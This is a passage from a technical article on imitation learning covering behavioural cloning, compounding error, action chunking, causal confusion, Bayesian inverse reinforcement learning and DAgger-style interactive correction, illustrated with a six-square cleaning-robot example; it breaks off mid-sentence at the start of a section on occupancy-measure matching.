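# Imitation learning in reinforcement learning and its Bayesian forms

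## What an imitation learner is given and what it must produce

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to act well using records of an expert's behaviour. It is related to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to specify that reward, and imitation learning is mainly for tasks where this is hard but demonstrating the behaviour is easy. The expert may be a person, a robot or another program, and the agent that learns from it is called the learner.

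It is hard to write down a reward for merging onto a busy motorway. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a reward of +1 for an action near the junction that reduces the speed difference between the merging car and the car beside it, and −1 for an action that increases it. This reward ignores the gap between cars, so a car that matches speed perfectly but merges a metre ahead of another still earns full reward. The designer must therefore add a term for the gap and decide how to weigh it against speed matching. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to specify because of such trade-offs. However, people merge every day, and there are recordings of them doing it.

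Arora and Doshi grant that a rough reward is good enough in many tasks. Demonstrations can still help in these tasks, because a reward may be easy to define but very hard to obtain. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of the board game Go in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but random play almost never achieves it, so the program AlphaGo started from records of human games.

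Imitation learning goes back to at least 1988, when Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a neural network on 1,200 simulated road images to steer a van. By 1990, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, his network could learn from a human driver in about five minutes. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, built decision trees from flight simulator logs and tested them as an autopilot on a fixed flight plan. In 1998 Russell stated the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to recover the reward from the behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since Kalman's work of 1964, under the name inverse optimal control.

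### The task as a Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A cleaning robot on six squares of floor is enough to show each part:

| A | B | C: dock, +10 |
|---|---|---|
| **D: start** | **E: puddle, −5** | **F** |

The states are the squares. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of ending up in each square after each action. For now, every move works as intended. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present square and action. The reward for occupying a square is 10 at the dock, where the episode ends, −5 in the puddle and 0 elsewhere.

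The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the dock's 10 points are worth 9 from one move away and 7.29 from three. The horizon is the number of decisions in one episode. The robot needs at least three decisions to reach the dock from D, so it could not get there with a horizon of two.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward of taking that action once and then following a given policy, here the best one. The Bellman equation ties these together. In the form that Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, use, with the reward attached to the state, it is

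$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

In words, a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that the best action leads to. Since each value depends on others, one can find them by starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation to all squares repeatedly. On this floor the values settle after four sweeps. The dock is worth 10, B and F are worth 9, A is worth 8.1, and the puddle is worth −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. At D, going up has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and going right has 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.79. The difference is due only to the puddle, since both routes take three moves.

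Uncertain moves change the calculation only slightly. Suppose the wheels slip at D, so that going up works four times in five and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The value of D then falls from 7.29 to about 7.11, because each failed attempt adds a step.

A planner that knows all of this can compute the best policy without taking any actions. A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards, and has to learn about them by acting.

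### From demonstrations to a policy or a reward

An imitation learner is typically given an MDP without the reward, and a set of demonstrations instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the textbook form, in which each demonstration is a sequence of states and actions together with a context, such as a description of the task or surroundings. On the six squares, one demonstration might go up from D, right from A, and right from B, ending at C.

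An imitation learner can use expert demonstrations in two broad ways. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly by supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the target. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then computes a policy that does well under that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* counts IRL as one of the two main approaches to imitation learning, while Sun and van der Schaar reserve the term "imitation learning" for methods that recover the behaviour itself and treat IRL as a parallel category. The wider usage is more convenient for comparing procedures.

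Both cloning and IRL rely on an assumption about the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. The fitting procedure doesn't use that assumption and will copy a bad driver as faithfully as a good one. The assumption is needed only to justify wanting the copy. IRL needs an assumption to infer the reward itself, because getting from "the expert avoided the puddle" to "the puddle is bad" requires a theory of how experts choose.

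The single demonstration contains no action for E or F, so a clone that strays there has nothing to copy, and one such mistake can lead to others (compounding error). The demonstration also leaves the reward ambiguous. A penalty of 5 or 50 in the puddle would explain the route, and so would a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good. Arora and Doshi trace this last observation to Ng and Russell and treat the ambiguity as one of the field's central difficulties.

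### What a Bayesian imitator can be uncertain about

When several hypotheses fit the data, one option is to keep all of them and attach a probability to each. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

$$p(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid h)\; p(h)}{p(\text{data})}.$$

Here p(h), the prior, is the probability of hypothesis h before the demonstrations, and p(data | h) is the probability of the demonstrations given h. The result is the posterior, the probability of h after the demonstrations. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. A hypothesis gains more weight the more likely it made the observed behaviour.

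Suppose the puddle carries a penalty of either 5 or 0, with a prior probability of one half each. Suppose also that the expert goes up from D nine times in ten if the penalty is 5, and picks either route with equal chance if it is 0. Such probabilities usually come from the Boltzmann-rational model of the expert, in which actions with higher Q-values are more probable. After one trip along the top row, the posterior probability that the penalty is 5 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. After five such trips, it is about 0.95.

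The hypothesis in that example was about the reward, but methods called "Bayesian" differ a good deal in what their hypotheses are about.

One candidate is the dynamics. Price and Boutilier give the learner a Dirichlet distribution over the outcomes of each action, which it updates by keeping counts. The expected probability of an outcome is its observed count plus its prior count, divided by the total of both counts for that action. Suppose the learner starts with a prior count of one success and one slip for going up from D, then tries it ten times and succeeds eight times. Its estimate of success is 9/12, or 0.75. Ten successes out of ten would give 11/12, leaving a probability of 1/12 for a slip it has never seen. In their method, implicit imitation, the learner also uses the state changes an expert causes as evidence about what its own actions can do.

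Bayesian IRL represents uncertainty about the expert's goal or reward as a posterior over reward functions. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a posterior instead of a single best guess. Real demonstrations are limited, which more data can fix, but several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

The remaining candidate is the expert's policy. Here the learner estimates how probable each action is for this expert in each state, without modeling why. If it starts with one imaginary count each for up and right at D, then sees eight trips that all go up, its expected probability of up is 9/10. At F, which the expert never visited, the estimate is still the prior. A posterior over policies can therefore show which states the demonstrations give no information about, but it can't be used to infer the expert's actions there unless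 the model links states to each other.

It matters which of these a method treats as unknown, because a method that wrongly assumes it knows one of them tends to attribute the resulting error to another. Suppose E is a thick rug with no penalty, but the wheels stick, and each attempt to leave succeeds only one time in five. The value of E is then about 5.8, and going right from D is worth about 5.2, so the expert still goes up, which is worth 7.29. A learner that assumes the floor is smooth and is uncertain only about the reward will conclude that E carries a penalty, when the expert was actually avoiding a delay.

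### The questions that decide which procedure applies

Demonstrations don't always include the expert's actions. A robot's log usually does, but a video doesn't. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, treats this as a main distinction and reserves the term "explicit imitation" for data with both states and actions. Without the actions, the learner has to infer them or match the states alone.

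A learner may be unable to perform the actions it is shown. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that one robot arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. Even a perfect record of the demonstration is then of limited use as a set of instructions, though it may still show which states are worth reaching.

Imitation learning problems differ in whether the learner can ask the expert for more help and whether it can practise, and either may be allowed without the other. Pomerleau noticed that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. An expert who stays available can supply the missing answers for the states that the learner reaches. A learner that can practise but can't ask may instead adjust its behaviour until it visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, which is called matching occupancy measures.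 A learner that can do neither has only the data it was given, and Sun and van der Schaar describe how this limits any improvement on what the expert showed. Practice on real machines also takes time, equipment, energy and human supervision, as Gao and colleagues note, and a failed attempt can break something.

If the learner knows its own reward, the demonstrations don't have to define the task, and the expert may even have been doing a different one. In Price and Boutilier's work, the learner knows its own reward, which may differ from the expert's.

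Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward holds up better than a policy when the task or the surroundings change after training, since even a different level of noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable. If a wall is placed between D and A on the six squares, the cloned policy keeps trying to move through it forever. A learner that has recovered the reward and knows about the wall plans again and crosses the puddle for 2.79.

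That argument holds only as far as the recovered reward is correct in places the expert avoided. If the true penalty is above 8.1, standing still is better than crossing, but trips along the top row alone aren't enough to tell a penalty of 5 from one of 50. The case for IRL over cloning is strong when conditions will change and the demonstrations are varied enough to determine the reward where it will matter. It is much weaker when the task is fixed and data is plentiful, and cloning is far less work.

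| Conditions | Procedure | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded and performable; no practice, no further questions | Behavioural cloning | A policy |
| As above, but the learner can practise and the expert can answer questions | Correction in the states the learner reaches | A policy |
| Actions recorded; practice possible, expert gone | Matching the expert's occupancy measure | A policy |
| States or video only | Imitation from observation, often with inferred actions | A policy |
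| States only; abilities may differ; own reward known; practice possible | Implicit imitation | A better model and better values for the learner |
| Actions recorded; a short list of possible goals | Bayesian goal inference | A posterior over goals |
| Actions recorded; reward unknown; conditions will change; planning or practice possible | IRL or Bayesian IRL | A reward, or a posterior over rewards |
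| Actions recorded; the learner must know where the data run out | Bayesian inference about the policy | A posterior over the expert's policy |

Projects often combine approaches from different rows. A team may start with behavioural cloning, because recorded actions are easy to use, and then let the learner practise from a policy that already behaves sensibly.

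## Copying the expert's recorded actions

Behavioural cloning needs only recorded states and actions. It doesn't require a reward, a simulator or further access to the expert, so it is usually the first method to try.

The practitioner first collects demonstrations and splits them into state-action pairs, then chooses a policy class, the set of policies that the fitting may pick from. For the six squares of floor, a table with one row per square is enough. For a robot with cameras, the class is usually a neural network, and each setting of the network's weights is one policy. A loss measures how badly a policy predicts the recorded actions, and an optimiser searches the class for a policy with a low loss. Finally, the practitioner runs the policy on the task to measure how well it does. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure, with the text so far as the state and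 the next token as the action.

If there are only a few possible actions, the simplest loss counts the steps on which the policy and the expert disagree. The log loss is more common in practice, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write cloning with it as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}.$$

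Here Π is the policy class, n is the number of demonstrations and H is the horizon. The sum runs over every recorded state s and action a. A step adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01.

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a common loss is the squared error. It works badly when the expert has several good ways to act. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a pillar by steering 20 degrees left and the other half by steering 20 degrees right. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is zero degrees, which leads into the pillar. A generative policy avoids this by learning the whole distribution of actions and drawing one from it. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so it can go left on one run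 and right on the next. However, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained diffusion policies on robot manipulation and saw little sign of such distinct choices in the output. Much of the success of generative policies may therefore have another cause.

### How small errors grow

A clone learns from states the expert reached, but when it runs, its own actions determine the next state. On the six squares, a clone that wrongly moves down from A lands on D, where the demonstration includes an action to copy, and loses only two moves. A clone that moves right from D lands in the puddle, where it has nothing to copy and may stay until the episode ends.

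To see how much this can matter, suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, independently, for as long as it is on the expert's path. Suppose also that it never recovers from the first mistake, so that this step and every later one is costly. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and the expected number of costly steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

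With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the left-hand side is about 37. If each error adds loss only on the step where it happens, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01, or 1. Both clones agree with the expert on 99% of the expert's states, so the roughly 37-fold difference comes entirely from what happens after a mistake.

The right-hand side, 50.5 here, grows with the square of the horizon. The exact sum grows almost as fast when errors are rare. At one error per 10,000 steps, the expected cost is about 0.5 over 100 steps and 2.0 over 200.

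Ross and Bagnell proved a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010. In Foster and colleagues' version, the clone's shortfall in expected total reward is at most a constant times R × H × L, where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, H is the number of steps, and L is the average error rate per step on the expert's states. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the bound is quadratic in H. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state task in which the shortfall is this large, so the bound can't be improved for all tasks when only the clone's average error rate is known.

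### Whether a longer task must be harder to clone

Foster and colleagues asked whether a different loss could do better. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that log-loss cloning satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where J is the expected total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone falls short by at most about 8.5% of R, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

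The proof works with whole episodes instead of single steps. Until its first deviation, the clone is on a path that the expert would also have taken, so it loses reward only in episodes with a deviation, and at most R in each. The 37-step calculation assumed independent errors, which put at least one mistake into 63% of episodes. A clone with the same 1% average error rate could instead be wrong at every step of one episode in a hundred and right in the rest, losing an average of one step per episode. The log loss controls the share of episodes that contain any mistake, which is more informative than the average error rate per step.

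The result holds only if the policy class contains the expert's policy, the total reward does not grow with the horizon, and the clone uses the same parameters at every step. If each step can earn up to 1, the bound grows linearly with the horizon, and separate parameters for each step make it quadratic again. Experts who randomise are harder to copy, because the shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step can also earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows quadratically with the horizon in the worst case.

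In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the clone the expert's network architecture with fresh random weights, so that the class contained the expert. The shortfall didn't grow with the horizon on a simulated walker or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Longer strings seem to need a more complex expert, and therefore a larger class. Consistent with this, the weights of the expert's network grew with the horizon.

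The first condition is easy to break in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that received the full state of a simulated body, then cloned them into policies that received only the three most recent observations. When these observations leave the state ambiguous, the policy class may not contain an exact copy of the expert, which is a case of misspecification. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, scaled the rewards so that an episode's total stayed between 0 and 1, and divided the shortfall by the clone's average prediction error. This ratio still rose strongly with the horizon.

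Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. This fits the theory, because if even the best policy in the class makes errors at some fixed rate, the older bound multiplies that rate by R × H, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The experimental evidence is less direct because it depends on comparing two papers that used different losses, and neither varied the mismatch alone.

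The episode argument depends on the clone sometimes matching the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can be impossible when actions are continuous. A learner can estimate a smooth function from n noiseless samples with an error of about 1/n, but its prediction can still differ from the true value with probability 1. Every episode then contains a deviation, and the clone's performance depends on whether tiny deviations shrink or grow.

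A clone's errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down after a disturbance both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The core of the proof is an example with two possible worlds and two coordinates. Near the resting point, the demonstrations vary only in the second coordinate, where both worlds and both experts look identical. With one choice of the example's constants, when a clone copies these demonstrations, each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by 1.5 + a in one world and by −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the strength of the clone's reaction to the error. Each expert uses the value of a that cancels the error in its own world.

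For the error to shrink, the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. That requires a to be below −0.5 in the first world and above −0.125 in the second, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. The best compromise is about −0.31. In either world, an error then grows by 19% per step and is 31 times as large after twenty steps.

The full theorem covers any learner that returns a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. For some system in the family, the extra cost is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap. For H = 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H and the bound applies to every algorithm and every kind of policy. Both results assume that the learner isn't given the dynamics and can't interact with the system.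 If it were given the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.

Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that bad systems exist but not how common they are. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the shortfall stays within a fixed multiple of the prediction error if the clone itself keeps the system stable. A long horizon is therefore much less worrying when the policy class can represent the expert and either exact copying is possible or small deviations die out under the clone's control.

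The error also stops growing exponentially if the expert's states are spread widely enough to reveal how the expert responds in every direction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The demonstrations then include small departures and the expert's corrections, which were missing when Pomerleau's drivers stayed in the middle of the road. The paper's guarantee assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, but it doesn't require querying the expert later.

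### Predicting several actions at once

Nearly every large behaviour-cloning project in robotics now uses action chunking. The policy predicts the next several actions from a single observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before observing again. This usually raises the success rate a lot, even though the robot ignores whatever happens between observations.

The common explanation is that chunking shortens the horizon. If a 100-step episode consists of ten chunks, the clone makes only ten decisions. With a 1% error rate per decision and no recovery, the expected number of bad steps falls from 37 to about 5, assuming that ten actions are as easy to predict as one.

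Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of chunking through stability. In the two-world example, both worlds settle if nobody reacts to the error, and the instability comes from the clone's reactions. The clone doesn't react during a chunk, so the disturbance dies out. When Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on a system of this kind, diffusion policies with chunking avoided exponential error growth. Random actions did better than every learned policy, which suggests that the learned reactions were harmful.

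Lazzati and colleagues tested the horizon explanation directly, using what they call a delayed policy. At each step, it predicts one action from an observation several steps old. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone, so it can't benefit from a shorter horizon. They compared the methods on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

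| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunks | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat chunking, so a shorter horizon isn't needed there. An old observation may help partly because the clone had drifted less when the observation was taken. For smooth deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound on error growth for delayed policies as for chunked ones.

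Another reason is that people pause during demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators reached the handle and then waited several steps before pulling. A clone that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it assigns some probability to waiting and the rest to moving. A delayed policy can use an observation from before the pause to time the pull.

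The Robomimic results need a further explanation. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain from chunking, but a delay chosen at random at every step recovered about 93% of it. This policy also decides at every step, so a shorter horizon can't account for most of the gain here either. Lazzati and colleagues call the remaining effect implicit ensembling. Training on chunks teaches the network to predict the same action from many different earlier observations, and using all of these predictions is more robust than relying on one. However, the most obvious way to use an ensemble is to average the predictions for each step, and this gave only 42.2% on Tool Hang, less than the fixed delay, which counts against this explanation.

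Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, place more emphasis on the expert's memory. Their policies always predicted 15 actions from two camera frames, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number on all four simulated tasks. When the expert was a program that used no more than those two frames, executing one action at a time worked best or nearly best. When they added hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program on one task, attaching a table leg, an intermediate number was best again.

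Compounding error still mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without pauses, executing four actions at a time worked best, but that advantage mostly disappeared with 200 or more. Each Libero task comes with only 50 demonstrations, so compounding error may explain why Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking did not help most on the tasks where old observations improved prediction most.

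If chunking makes up for a lack of memory, a clone with more memory should need it less. Zeng and colleagues found this on all four tasks and on two real-world tasks with a two-armed robot. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs, while the best two-frame policy reached 90.6%. With 200 demonstrations, long memory and such short execution still did worse. This fits Lazzati and colleagues' remark that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data needed.

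The disagreement isn't fully settled. Zhang and colleagues report that chunking helps on Tool Hang even when the expert has no memory and the clone receives the full state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this is because the dataset is small, or because it keeps only the successful runs of an expert that succeeded about 70% of the time, which changes the expert's apparent behaviour. It makes sense to test several execution lengths for each dataset rather than reuse one that worked elsewhere, since the best length can improve success by tens of percentage points.

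### Cues that accompany the action

More memory gives the clone more chances to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Zeng and colleagues say this problem, called causal confusion, is why most cloned robot policies receive only one or two frames.

Suppose a recording of a driver contains 10,000 steps and the driver's action changes only 200 times. A policy that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time. If the input includes the previous action, or enough past frames to work it out, training can settle on this rule long before the policy learns to recognise traffic lights and pedestrians. When a driver is waiting at a red light, the car's being still a moment ago is a very good predictor that it will be still now, although the red light is the reason.

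The two rules give the same action for almost all of the recording but different actions when the clone drives. The previous action is now the clone's own, so a car that has stopped at a red light stays there when the light turns green. More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily fix this, because the previous action predicts the next one just as reliably in them. Song and colleagues mention a related problem, the latching effect, which arises when a clone conditions on past actions that came from the expert during training.

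Changing only the suspected cue tests for causal confusion. If the clone drives off at a green light when its input shows its own car moving, but not when it shows the car stationary, it is probably relying on its past motion. Removing past motion from the input would prevent this, but would also remove information the clone needs to time a pause. An alternative is to collect demonstrations in which the cue and the real reason call for different actions.

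### Why low error on held-out actions isn't enough

Researchers normally keep some demonstrations out of training and check how well the clone predicts the actions in them. A causally confused clone can easily pass this test because the held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue.

A policy can also have low held-out error and still fail even when nothing is wrong with the cues. In one training run on their difficult stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that held-out loss kept falling while the policy performed worse when run. The version with the lowest held-out loss was therefore one of the worse policies.

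The system in that run was built to be difficult, but Lazzati and colleagues report similar mismatches between held-out error and success rate on standard robot tasks. In several Libero tasks, a clone that used the current observation predicted held-out actions about as well as the best delayed version, yet chunking raised the success rate substantially. On Robomimic, a policy with a well-chosen delay had a lower held-out error than the chunked policy but succeeded less often. They use held-out error to analyse how well a policy fits the data and explicitly say they don't treat it as a measure of success.

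Held-out states come from the expert's runs, so they can't be used to test what the clone does after a mistake. The average error over these states also gives every step the same weight. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and on one of them the robot has to close its gripper. A clone that gets only this step wrong has an error of 1% and never completes the task. Another clone with the same error might make only harmless mistakes on the way to the object and still complete the task.

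A high held-out error is still a useful warning that the clone hasn't learned much. But one has to run the clone to find out whether it works, often more times than people expect. For example, eighteen successes in twenty runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

The runs can also suggest why a clone fails. If it does well in short episodes but much worse in longer ones of the same task, compounding error is likely. If it hovers over an object and repeats the same approach without ever grasping, as Zeng and colleagues' two-frame policies did with the table leg, it may have too little memory to detect that it has already lined up. If it keeps acting the same way when the scene changes, it may be following its own past actions. The runs also show which states the clone reaches that the expert never visited. If the expert is still available, the DAgger algorithm can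 collect the right actions for those states.

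## Correcting the learner in the states it reaches

DAgger fills gaps in the demonstrations by collecting the expert's choice of action in states the learner reaches. If the expert is no longer available, a learner that can interact with the environment may instead match the expert's occupancy measure, which describes how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there.

### Asking the expert again

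Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. This is ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. The learner runs its policy and records the states it reaches.
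3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the practitioner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the six-square example, if the clone strays into the puddle at E in the first round, the dataset gains the expert's action for E, which is to go up.

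In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions while the learner runs. Otherwise a very bad first policy may fill the dataset with states that later policies never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, where a procedure has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Refitting to all the data so far has this property for strongly convex losses. It follows that at least one of DAgger's policies does nearly as well on its own states as the best policy in the class does on the states from all rounds. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and C is the expected total cost of an episode, that policy satisfies

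$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + u\,H\,\varepsilon + O(1).$$

H is the horizon, and ε is the average loss of that best policy in hindsight. This loss is at least the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert. The last term stays constant as the horizon grows. The number u measures recoverability, defined as the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

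The proof compares policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Increasing t by one replaces one expert decision with a learner decision. This adds no cost if the two agree and at most u if they don't, so the total extra cost over H steps is at most u × H × ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, a u of 3 limits the extra cost to about 3, apart from the constant. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is 100 and the limit is also 100, which is no better than the quadratic bound for cloning. On the six squares, the worst single mistake is moving from B or F into the puddle, which reduces the expected reward from 9 to 2.79 even though the expert then leaves at once. A clone that never leaves the puddle would collect −5 / (1 − 0.9), or −50, from there.

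However, the ε in this bound may be larger than the clone's error rate on the expert's states. The learner's states are more varied, and a simple policy may not be able to copy the expert in all of them. The number of rounds the guarantee requires also grows with u and H.

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A human provided the expert steering, and the policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round was one lap, with about 1,000 labelled states. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. This took about 15,000 labelled game steps, or about 50 minutes of driving at five decisions per second. Giving the clone more of the expert's laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries.

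In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, cloning also stopped improving as the data grew. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away and so its data had no examples of getting free. DAgger collected 5,000 labelled states in each of 20 rounds, and with its best version Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 units long.

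### What a label costs

The planning program could label 100,000 states, but a person would tire, so it matters how labeling effort is measured. As *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) explains, recent theory shows that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in general when effort is measured per trajectory. But the paper proves that interactive methods can do better when effort is measured per state and mistakes are easy to recover from.

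The method in that proof, STAGGER, uses only one expert label per round. This might help because neighbouring states in a run are often nearly the same. With 1,000 labels and 100-step episodes, the expert could label ten complete runs or one state from each of 1,000 runs, and the second option is likely to cover many more situations.

A variant called WARM-STAGGER begins with ordinary demonstrations, so that the expert doesn't use its first answers to correct an untrained policy. In simulated control tasks, interactive and hybrid methods consistently beat cloning as long as an interactive label took only modestly more effort to obtain than a recorded one. That condition is easy to meet when the expert is a program, but with a person it depends on the interface.

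Several methods need fewer expert labels because they ask only about selected states. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes LazyDAgger, which uses a second network to estimate how uncertain the action is. The paper's own method, CRSAIL, lets the learner finish an episode and then asks in one batch about states far from the existing data, so the expert doesn't have to be ready to take over in real time. It uses conformal prediction to calibrate the distance threshold on data. But distance from the data doesn't measure danger, so a method that relies on it may miss a mistake in a familiar state. A learner can also choose its questions by how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the expert's goal.

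When the expert is a person and the learner is a robot, even giving a label is difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so the expert has trouble giving good corrections. In HG-DAgger, a variant, the person watches, takes over when the robot enters an unsafe state, and returns control once it is safe again. The person drives normally during a takeover and doesn't have to label every state.

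The person provides fewer labels but must watch continuously, and the dataset will lack corrections for mistakes they didn't notice. Fewer takeovers are therefore weak evidence that the learner has improved, since the supervisor may have become less careful. Gao and colleagues write that, for robots in general, fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or stop it from finishing the task.

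Other recent systems let the person push against the robot, with force feedback, while its policy keeps running, so the corrections stay close to the states the policy reaches. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* argues that this leaves the expert to match the policy, and proposes making the policy adapt to the expert instead.

### When the expert has no useful answer

Some states have no good action. If a car is already sliding off a cliff, no label for that state will help, and the useful correction is for a state several seconds earlier. In other states a good action exists, but the expert doesn't know it. A driver who has never skidded may give a confident but wrong answer about how to steer out of a skid, and the learner will copy it.

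A program can label any state, but its answers may depend on information that the learner lacks. Suppose a puddle is on either the upper or the lower route, and the robot has to spend one step looking to find out which. An expert that can already see the puddle always takes the dry route and never looks. The learner then sees the same starting image labeled "up" in half of the cases and "right" in the other half, and it won't learn to look first however many labels it gets.

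Song and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem, in which recent observations reveal most but not all of the state. They used the same full-state experts and three-observation policies as in their cloning experiments, and compared DAgger with reinforcement learning from those observations. As they added more motor noise, DAgger became less competitive.

A possible explanation comes from their model, in which copying is competitive when the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that more labels don't remove. They also found that an expert trained with extra motor noise could be better to learn from than one trained for the actual task. Such an expert seems to act more smoothly, so the learner makes a smaller error in its action when it confuses two similar states. It therefore makes sense to consider both an expert's own score and how well the learner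 can copy it when choosing one.

### Practising until the visits match

A learner that practises instead of asking tries to match the expert's occupancy measure. For any policy π, this measure is

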